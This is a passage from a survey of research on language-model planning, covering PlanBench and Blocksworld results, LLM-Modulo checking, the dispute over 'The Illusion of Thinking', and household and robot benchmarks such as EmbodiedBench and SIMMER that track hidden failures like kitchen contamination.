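| Reasoning for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Reasoning for table-to-stack problems | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The results reported by Stechly and colleagues show more transfer than their text suggests, which says that only the most specific prompt came near the full improvement. A prompt written for any Blocksworld problem helped GPT-4 almost as much as the most specific one, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general prompt. However, these test problems start with every block on the table, so they don't require the first half of the general procedure, which is to unstack the blocks. The same prompt brought no meaningful gain on the general problems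 it was written for, many of which do require unstacking.

The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks. As the goal stack grew taller than these, accuracy fell steeply whichever prompt was used, and the gains from reasoning disappeared beyond a handful of blocks, although the procedure is the same at any height. Sampling five plans and taking the most common one did not fix this, because the five plans were all different for most problems.

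One explanation is that the models copied the form of the examples without learning the procedure, and another is that they learned it but made occasional mistakes. A model that got each action right 97% of the time would finish 89% of three-block stacks but only 31% of twenty-block stacks. Stechly and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations using arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, answered all 118 possible one-step problems correctly, yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell sharply on long expressions. The researchers concluded that GPT-4-Turbo had not learned the procedure. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right bracket and copying everything else unchanged, which the one-step problems did not test.

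Reasoning examples did transfer to longer problems in one task, which involved a coin that people flip or don't flip. GPT-4-Turbo was perfect up to four flips and stayed above 90% accuracy until 31, but the task requires little more than counting. In Blocksworld, prompts helped much only when they were so specific that a person had more or less written the solution into them.

### Letting a program check the plan

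When a language model's plans are unreliable but a program can check them exactly, it makes sense to combine the two. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University built PlanBench and also rewrote the ReAct prompts, has made the best-known case for this. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics tests it. One critic might check preconditions and another a time limit. The errors they find go back into the prompt, and the model proposes new plans until one passes every check.

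Such a system is sound, meaning every plan it outputs satisfies the critics' rules, even if the model's first guesses were poor. It is not guaranteed to be complete, because it finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a valid one.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that planning requires two things: knowing what actions exist and what they do, and fitting them together so that no action undoes what another needs. They accept that LLMs have a great deal of knowledge about actions, but think that many claims about planning rest on tests of that knowledge alone. A wedding plan, for example, can look complete because nobody checks whether each step is possible after the one before it. They also argue that a program that takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question, can't be reasoning in a principled way.

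In their view, a model can't do the critics' job either. The group had tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours, and found it no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

In *LLM+P* (2023), the model translates a request into PDDL, a classical planner finds the plan, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language. *LLM+P* reports optimal plans for most of a set of robot planning problems, while LLMs alone usually failed to produce even a workable plan. The method also ran on a home robot. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this treats LLMs as "glorified translators" and wastes their broad, if unreliable, knowledge of the world. The classical planner can also handle only problems that its formal language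 can express.

### Models trained to reason

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) report in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that a more elaborate prompt let a model, without an outside checker, beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. Training, however, made a larger difference than prompting.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had tested it on PlanBench in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM stands for large reasoning model). The best earlier model had solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, and none had reached 5% on the Mystery version. With no examples in the prompt, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery problems. It solved 37.3% on a new version with random strings. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered its Mystery score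 to 41.6%.

This is much stronger evidence for the value of reasoning than anything the prompting experiments had produced. However, it does not isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because o1-preview was trained differently from the earlier models and OpenAI kept its reasoning hidden. The reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open model, is visible. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it solves a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than for ordinary Blocksworld.

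The same tests showed how much o1-preview still lacked:

- On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%.
- Of 100 problems with an impossible goal, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.
- It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.
- It took 40 seconds on an average Blocksworld problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

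Valmeekam and colleagues had described earlier models as "approximate retrievers" that recall plans they have seen, but they called o1 an approximate reasoner. They noted that it spends more computation on some questions than on others, so the argument that models can't reason because they spend constant time per token no longer applies. They still wanted an outside checker, partly because of cost. A cheaper model paired with a checker in an LLM-Modulo loop had already solved 82% of a subset of their Blocksworld problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) then put o1 itself in the loop, where it proposed much better plans that could still be wrong.

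### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that training a model to reason only delays its failure as problems get larger. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on four puzzles of adjustable size: Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, river crossing and Blocksworld. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero past a certain size.

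Much of the argument that followed was about scoring. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of N discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen, and the models had to write out every move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the test confused finding a solution with writing it out. Because Hanoi repeats one simple rule, a solution may be easy to find but too long to write within the output limit.

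The reply also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these, N actors and their N agents cross in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition for a solution to exist:

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

A boat that holds three people can carry at most five pairs across. With six pairs, every answer scores zero, including the correct answer that the puzzle can't be solved, so scores on those puzzles are not evidence that a model plans poorly.

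The objection that the models failed because they ran out of tokens is weaker. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that token use dropped sharply once a puzzle was too hard for the models, whereas models that were running out of tokens should have used their full allowance. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested only Tower of Hanoi, allowed 30,000 tokens, and concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint.

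The failures on Tower of Hanoi were therefore probably real for the models of early 2025, but they didn't mark a permanent limit. Within months, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift-scheduling problem, which is longer than the Tower of Hanoi solution for ten discs. The test also matters less for robots than the paper's title suggests, because a robot rarely has to produce a thousand moves without seeing their results. An agent that sees the pegs after every move only has to choose the next move each time.

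### Scores for the models of 2025 and 2026

That 1,729-step plan comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), the most direct challenge to the earlier verdict. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, and later extended the study to 2026 models. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. Each model wrote its plan without tools, and VAL checked it. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

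| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical, 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the competition winner. Replacing the names with random ones reduced its total by only 14. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone, so it may still have drawn on memory for those. It never recognised the other four domains, but lost only seven of 141 problems there.

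Results varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern, while LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. The classical planners typically needed seconds on a single core, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examined the length of plans as well as their validity. Gemini 3 Pro produced the shortest possible plans for some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas LAMA struggled from about 25. These problems suit a simple procedure because the goal blocks start in separate towers, so the model can uncover each one independently. Gemini still solved only about 58% of them, and 21% with the shortest plan. When each tower held two goal blocks, it solved about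 the same share but only 10% optimally.

PlanBench has little room left to measure improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on four PlanBench problem sets, two of which use misleading names in their problems. Adding a system that first turned the problem into PDDL, much as LLM+P does, did not meaningfully change that score. The system helped GPT-5.4, which scored 100% on three of the sets with it and much lower without it, and raised the smaller GPT-5-mini from 77% to 92%.

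Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested some of the newest models on a board of four by four squares with numbered tiles and one gap. The model saw the board once and had to write every move without tools. Cheng and Ling split the score into three factors:

score = R × Q × E

R is the share of plans with no illegal move, Q is the share of legal plans that reach the goal, and E is the average, over successful plans, of the shortest possible length divided by the actual length. The table covers 960 attempts per model on puzzles whose shortest solutions have 10 to 40 moves.

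| Model | R | Q | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 63% | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 97% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The three strongest models completed every puzzle, including another 240 attempts at puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves. But their plans included more unnecessary moves as the puzzles grew. On the longest ones, Astra averaged 71 more moves than necessary. Extra moves do no harm in a puzzle on paper, but they give a robot more chances to fail. A robot that completed each action 98% of the time, with no retries, would finish a 55-step plan 33% of the time and a 126-step plan only 8% of the time.

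### Which of the early claims still hold

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that LLMs can't produce executable plans on their own. This was a fair summary of the models they had tested, but it is wrong about the best models of 2026. Changing the names in a problem also no longer destroys a model's ability to plan, though it still affects weaker systems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld, and an LLM's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%.

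The claim that reasoning prompts hardly help is too broad. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models, deliberately chosen to predate reasoning models, on 40 solvable problems in five domains. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45.0% to 62.5%, but did not help the smaller Flash-Lite. With so few problems, neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, which makes the model generate and score several partial plans, used 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models. Success rates varied more between models than between prompts.

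Kambhampati's argument that language models need an outside checker has held up better than his argument that they can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without VAL could not have told which ones. Checking also lets a less capable model do well. In *EvoPlan* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposes and repairs plans, and VAL and Fast Downward check whether they are valid. This system solved all the Blocksworld problems with ordinary or gibberish names and 76.7% of the Mystery version, which uses misleading words.

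Models tested on impossible tasks still usually fail to recognise them. The systems in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study identified 32 of 360 impossible cases. Cheng and Ling's puzzles all had solutions, so the perfect scores on them do not show whether newer models can recognise impossible tasks.

### From a valid plan to a working robot

A checker can test a plan only against the description it has. If the cup-of-milk task is written in PDDL with the goal "milk in cup", VAL will accept a plan that leaves the fridge open, because the goal doesn't mention the door. Similarly, if the model in LLM+P leaves the door out of its translation, the classical planner will return a plan that is valid for the PDDL but may leave the fridge open. A sound checker or planner therefore leaves the hard part to whoever writes the description, and nobody has written down everything that matters in a household.

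Formal problems also describe the whole state in words, while a robot has to work it out from camera images. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial puzzles such as mazes, knots and pipes. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the models on its main set, averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, and people scored 99.9%. A model that plans very well from a list of facts can therefore still plan poorly in space.

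Models that can write a correct plan don't always check the state before acting, either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let their models act one step at a time, with tools for inspecting the state, and ended the run at the first action whose preconditions did not hold. This should have been no harder than planning in advance, because an agent could read the whole description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. But GPT-4o, which solved 77.5% of the problems with a plan written in advance, solved at most 40% this way. Across all the agents, only 7% of actions came after a fresh check of the state. Ending the run at the first mistake is a strict rule, better suited to robots handling fragile objects than to those handling wooden blocks.

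In the formal problems, every permitted action succeeds, so choosing the actions is the whole task. In robot manipulation, choosing the actions may be the smaller part of the task. *Embo-Harness* (2026) had a general-purpose model control a robot, either planning and acting together or first dividing the task into subtasks in a separate call. The separate call took more time and did not improve performance.

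## Where household plans break, 2024–2026

A program can check a household plan only if somebody has written down what the finished task looks like. Huang and colleagues had no such descriptions in 2022, so they paid people to read the plans and judge them. From 2024, several research groups wrote each goal as a list of facts that must be true at the end. They ran each plan in a simulator and compared the final state with the list, so a plan that reads well still fails if it leaves an object in the wrong place.

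### Letting the simulator judge

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built *LoTa-Bench* to replace human judges, who are slow and expensive and often work with custom set-ups that other groups can't easily reproduce. It uses two sets of household tasks, each in its own simulator. ALFRED, in AI2-THOR, has tasks such as heating a mug, and the other set, in VirtualHome, has tasks such as putting away groceries. The VirtualHome goals were already in a form a program could check, but the tasks had no written instructions, so the team collected them from online workers.

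The planner resembles SayCan without the value functions and chooses from 214 skills for ALFRED. The agent has the location of every object, and the simulator carries out each skill if its preconditions hold, so the test covers only planning.

A version of GPT-3 completed 21% of the ALFRED tasks, and GPT-4 completed 40% in a slightly different set-up. On the multi-part VirtualHome tasks, GPT-3 completed 41% of the parts on average and GPT-4 completed 34%. In 2022, human judges had accepted 66% of GPT-3's plans after matching. The tasks and the version of GPT-3 were different, but the gap suggests that people reading a plan overlook errors that would make it fail when carried out.

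Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-3's 162 failures on ALFRED by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 31.5% | Takes a pan when the task needs a pot |
| Wrong action | 28.4% | Picks up a tomato that it should slice |
| Ignores the scene | 13.0% | Reaches for an object in a closed drawer |
| Unclear or incorrect instruction | 11.7% | The request says "glass" and means a cup |
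| Ignores physical limits | 9.3% | Puts an object on a full table |
| Misreads the instruction | 6.2% | Confuses a desk lamp with a floor lamp |

The success rate of Meta's LLaMA 2 13B ranged from 9.6% to 17.8% depending on which 12 solved examples were randomly chosen for the prompt. With feedback on failed actions, LLaMA 2 70B completed 50 of 208 tasks instead of 45, but the 13B model completed 37 instead of 44.

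Training had the largest effect. Fine-tuning LLaMA 1 30B on ALFRED raised its success rate there from 13.7% to 60.1% but cut the score on the VirtualHome tasks from 32.2% to 10.4%. The planner had therefore learned ALFRED's procedures rather than how to plan in any home.

### Testing the parts of planning separately

A single success rate doesn't show whether a model misread the request or forgot a step. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, therefore tested four abilities one at a time and left the rest of the work to existing data or ordinary software:

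- *Goal interpretation:* the model turns a request into a formal list of conditions.
- *Subgoal decomposition:* it lists the intermediate states on the way to the goal, and a search program looks for actions that reach each one.
- *Action sequencing:* it writes the actions themselves.
- *Transition modelling:* it writes the preconditions and effects of each action, and a classical planner tries to find a plan with them.

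The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, which can specify an order as well as a final state. A run satisfies "φ₁ then φ₂" if, for some moment k, the part up to k satisfies φ₁ and the part after k satisfies φ₂. The goal for browsing the internet, for example, is that the character is on the chair, then holds the mouse and keyboard, then faces the computer.

The team tested 18 models on 338 VirtualHome instructions, averaging 8.8 steps, and on 100 longer tasks from BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark, averaging 14.6 steps. Three of the stronger models scored as follows.

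| Ability | Simulator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation (F₁) | VirtualHome | 36.5 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| | BEHAVIOR | 79.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Subgoals | VirtualHome | 87.6 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| | BEHAVIOR | 49.0 | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| Actions | VirtualHome | 71.5 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| | BEHAVIOR | 47.0 | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Average of the four abilities | VirtualHome | 63.3 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
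| | BEHAVIOR | 59.8 | 64.2 | 74.9 |

F₁ combines precision P, the share of the model's conditions that belong in the goal, with recall R, the share of the true conditions that the model found:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found most of the right goal conditions but added many wrong ones, with a recall of 69.6%, a precision of 21.7% and an F1 score of 33.0%. Models often wrongly included intermediate steps in the goal. For the task "drink", GPT-4o's goal included an open freezer, so a planner that followed it literally would leave the freezer open.

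Models also copied the wording of everyday speech. People say "put the chicken on the table" when they mean on a plate, and for the task "serve a meal" every model put the chicken directly on the table.

On the longer BEHAVIOR tasks, the most common error in action sequences was a missing step, such as taking something out of a box without opening it. This error caused 36% of GPT-4o's plans to fail, compared with 6% of plans by o1-preview, the reasoning model. This is a large improvement on plans of realistic length, consistent with o1-preview's lead on PlanBench. In VirtualHome, however, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o because 6.6% of its answers were in a format the program couldn't read and 11.5% named objects or actions that didn't exist.

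The transition scores are easy to misread. The preconditions and effects that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for VirtualHome had an F₁ of only 34.1%, yet the classical planner found a plan with them 91.9% of the time, the highest rate of any model. Any plan the planner finds counts as a success, and plans are easier to find when preconditions are missing. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that such plans may not work in the actual environment.

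*ReCAPA* (April 2026) reported that its system averaged 72.2 on BEHAVIOR, still behind o1-preview. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) addressed only goal interpretation. It fine-tuned a model to follow the benchmark's output conventions, then trained it to rank its own candidate answers, and outperformed both simple and chain-of-thought prompting. If learning the conventions accounts for part of the improvement, some of the low goal scores probably reflect unfamiliar notation rather than misunderstood requests.

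### Adding a camera and an arm

Neither benchmark gives the model a camera. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, tested 19 models that accept images on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments:

- *EB-ALFRED* has 300 household tasks and builds on LoTa-Bench's version of the simulator.
- *EB-Habitat* has 300 tasks of moving objects around a home. The agent can walk only to furniture, so it has to search for things.
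- *EB-Navigation* has 300 tasks of finding an object by small moves and turns.
- *EB-Manipulation* has 228 tasks with a robot arm. The model writes seven numbers for each movement, such as [57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25, 1], which set the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it is open.

At each turn, the harness makes the model describe the image, reflect on earlier actions, reason about the goal, write a plan in words and convert it into commands. The main experiments kept these steps and removed other inputs. On 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 10 percentage points without simulator feedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by eight. Removing all ten solved examples cut success from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude to about 40% for both.

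Removing the images made no clear difference to household planning. GPT-4o scored 56.3% on EB-ALFRED with images and 58.0% without them, but its navigation score fell from 57.7% to 17.4%. EB-ALFRED gives the agent a list of skills that name the objects, and text that explains failed actions, so the agent can do the tasks with almost no visual information. A good EB-ALFRED score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find its way around a real kitchen.

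EmbodiedBench examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures. In EB-ALFRED, 55% were planning errors, 41% reasoning errors and only 4% perception errors. The most common specific errors were missing steps (23%) and invalid actions (22%). In 17% the model failed to notice a mistake in its own history, and in 13% it stopped early because it wrongly judged the task complete. In the robot-arm tasks, perception errors accounted for 33% of failures and inaccurate movements for most of the rest.

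*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same four environments, with and without tools (separate programs and models that the main model can call for jobs such as recognising objects).

| Success rate | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2025 | 64% | 68% | 58% | 29% |
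| GPT-5 | 62% | 57% | 57% | 27% |
| Claude 4.6 | 81% | 67% | 62% | 37% |
| Claude 4.6 with tools | 92% | 77% | 85% | 38% |

Small differences in score mean little, because a change in the set-up can move a score as much as a new model does. Zhou and colleagues report 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on EB-ALFRED, while *RoboAgent* (2026) lists it at 67.7%. In navigation, tools raised the small open model Qwen3-8B from 42% to 80%, close to Claude 4.6 with the same tools, which suggests that the tools handled most of the navigation. Tools hardly helped with tasks that used the robot arm.

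*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the strongest of autumn 2026, on 157 planning tasks from established household, navigation and science benchmarks. With one attempt per task, Astra completed 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1%, Fable 63.7% and Opus 5.5 48.4%. There were only eight tasks that all ten models completed, and seven of those came from a symbolic version of VirtualHome, the kind of test that most of the 2022 work relied on.

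### Errors that block nothing

Tests like these compare the final state with the goal and usually ignore everything else. A robot that puts the apple in the fridge and leaves the tap running can still pass. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a kitchen environment that tracks such side effects.

The kitchen is a set of rules with no pictures or physics. Its 77 actions and 262 objects come from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the definitions and people corrected them. The 100 tasks range from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes and average 26.6 actions. The model reads the task and the kitchen's specification, then writes the complete plan in advance.

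A program then runs the plan. Before each action, it checks the preconditions and records any that fail. It continues to the end even after a failure, so one plan can have several. It also tracks facts that no precondition covers. For instance, when raw meat touches a surface, the surface becomes contaminated, and so does the next food to touch it. After the last action, the program checks for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances still switched on.

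Lu and colleagues classify failures by whether the agent gets a signal and whether it can still repair the damage.

| Failure | Example | Does the kitchen refuse an action? | Can a later action repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Grabbing an egg while holding a bowl | Yes | Usually |
| Latent, reversible | Leaving the oven on | No | Yes, if the agent notices |
| Latent, irreversible | Cutting salad on a board that held raw chicken | No | No |

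In the last example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board and cooks it, then slices vegetables on the same unwashed board and serves them as a salad. Cooking made the chicken safe but left the board contaminated. The robot has its knife and the vegetables are in place, so every precondition holds and every action succeeds. Washing the board afterwards doesn't make the salad safe, because the bacteria are already on the vegetables.

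Whether the mistake is irreversible depends on the dish, though. Under the kitchen's rules, contamination doesn't count as a failure if the robot cooks the food afterward, so the same mistake would be harmless in a stew. A cook who noticed it in time could also throw the vegetables away and start again.

The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had no failures and how many had at least one failure of each kind.

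| Model | Error-free | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

The length of the plans helps explain these poor figures. If errors were independent, a model that got each action right about 93% of the time would produce a fully correct 27-action plan 13% of the time. The result is still serious because nearly every recipe needs all of its actions.

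Most immediate failures came from plans that ignored the robot's physical limits. Plans had the robot grab an egg while its hand was full or slice a lemon before picking up the knife. They also had it open a fridge that was already open and pour from empty containers.

Most latent failures came from contamination passing between objects. Others came from skipping steps that recipes don't mention, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it, and from neglecting the kitchen once the food was ready. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in the most plans, but over half of those plans had no irreversible failures. Claude Opus 4.6 had latent failures in 29 plans, 28 of which included an irreversible one.

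### Foresight and feedback in the same kitchen

Lu and colleagues then tried several ways of prompting GPT-5.4. Their own method, counterfactual foresight, has the model predict what each action will change before committing to it, check for unmet preconditions and hidden hazards, and revise the action if it finds any. Self-Refine, an older method, has the model write a full draft and then correct it against a checklist. The few-shot prompt contains examples of latent failures. Only ReAct and Inner Monologue give the model the state of the kitchen after each action.

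| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Few-shot examples | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| ProgPrompt | 2.64 | 1.83 | 19% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, since the model received feedback on each one and could respond. But it had nearly twice as many latent failures as the plain prompt, and fewer of its plans were clean. The feedback gave no sign that the board was dirty. Lu and colleagues also note that replanning adds actions, and each extra action is another chance to spread contamination or leave something on. The results from ALFWorld and SayCan's kitchen that favour feedback came from tasks where the failures that counted were mostly visible,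 so they don't carry over to this kind of error.

Lu and colleagues conclude that ProgPrompt, which writes plans as programs with checks, did worse than the plain prompt. It had more failures per plan (4.47 against 2.86), but it also produced more error-free plans (19% against 13%). Its failures were concentrated in fewer plans, perhaps because one wrong assumption in a program affects many later lines. For a robot that must get the whole meal right, the share of error-free plans is the better measure, and ProgPrompt did slightly better on it.

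LLM+P had done well on simpler robot problems but produced no usable plan in 100 tasks. Every task failed at the stage where the classical planner takes over.

To find out which part of the foresight prompt did the work, Lu and colleagues tested its two halves separately.

| Failures per plan, GPT-5.4 | Plain prompt | With state tracking | With safety checks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
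| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Keeping track of what the robot holds and which doors are open cut immediate failures by 61% and left latent ones unchanged. Safety checks halved the latent failures and barely affected the immediate ones. The improvement thus depends on which facts the prompt directs the model to reason about, so "reasoning about the state" is too broad a description of what helps.

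### What the models knew about the rules

The test was fair for immediate failures, judging by the prompts in the paper's appendix. The plain prompt lists every object with its state and location, and every action with its preconditions and effects. It also includes the rules that the robot can hold only one object at a time and must open a container before taking anything out, so a model that grabs an egg with a full hand has broken a rule it was given.

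State tracking alone did nothing for latent failures, probably because a model could track the state exactly as the prompt describes it and never predict the dirty board. The plain prompt never mentions hygiene or switching off the stove. In the published definition, putting an object on a surface has two effects, which are that the object is on the surface and the hand is empty. The program that checks the plan also adds contamination.

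The foresight prompt, by contrast, lists using the same board for raw protein and vegetables, touching ready-to-eat food with unwashed hands, and serving uncooked eggs. The Self-Refine checklist includes washing hands and vegetables and turning off heat sources and water. These items are very close to the errors that the final check counts, so some of the reduction in latent failures comes from telling the model what will be checked.

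The baseline is still a fair test of whether a model applies safety knowledge unasked. Someone who asks a household robot for a salad shouldn't have to mention salmonella, and GPT-5.4 surely had the relevant facts in its training data. Models failed in a similar way in NetHack, where they ate rotten food that they knew to be deadly. But the plain prompt is a poor test of whether a model can plan safely once it knows the rules. A few of the rules are also stricter than ordinary practice, since many careful cooks never wash an egg.

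Some of the gains may also come from extra reasoning rather than from the foresight prompt. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extended thinking switched on only for the foresight prompt. The other four models kept the same settings for both prompts, and their results were much less consistent.

| Error-free plans | Plain | Self-Refine | Foresight |
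|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (more reasoning with foresight) | 13 | 35 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (more reasoning with foresight) | 11 | 44 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 27 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DeepSeek's result shows that the prompt can help a good deal on its own. For the two strongest models, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra reasoning. Running the plain prompt at high effort, with the hazards listed, would mostly settle this. Foresight also improves on Self-Refine mainly by reducing immediate failures. GPT-5.4 had latent failures in 14 plans with Self-Refine and 17 with foresight.

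The final check can also be too lenient. Lu and colleagues give a cake without baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but their published procedure checks only for unsafe food and appliances left on. It doesn't test whether the right ingredients went into the dish or whether the fridge door was left open. A plan counted as error-free might still produce a flat cake, so 54% is probably too high as an estimate of plans that would make a good dinner.

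In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) use a program instead of the language model to predict the results of actions. Where the environment's rules are known, the program computes the state that would follow from each currently possible action, and the model chooses among these states. The system also retrieves similar past situations and warns the model when it returns to an earlier state. It improved success by up to 19% and 37% on two versions of Robotouille, a cooking benchmark. They turned the lookahead off in ALFWorld, where the agent can't know in advance what an action will reveal. The program would also predict the dirty board only if someone had written the rule that raw chicken contaminates what it touches.

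### Believing that the task is done

A robot also has to detect when it has finished a task. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) used four 2025 models to control a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room home. Each model received text descriptions of its surroundings and called tools to look around, move, grab and place. It was prompted to reason step by step and had a scratchpad for its plans. At the end, the model reported whether it had succeeded, and the simulator checked the actual state.

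In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube away on a shelf. Once it had done that, its second task was to swap the mug and the cube, which required a temporary place to put one of them.

| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 | 75.5% of 306 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 | 66.2% of 320 |
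| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 | 44.4% of 81 |

Every run started from the same arrangement of objects, so the figures measure consistency on two problems rather than general skill at household work. Claude succeeded in all 16 runs, but a model that fails one run in ten would do the same about 19% of the time. The team ran compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek on its own computers, which may have lowered their scores.

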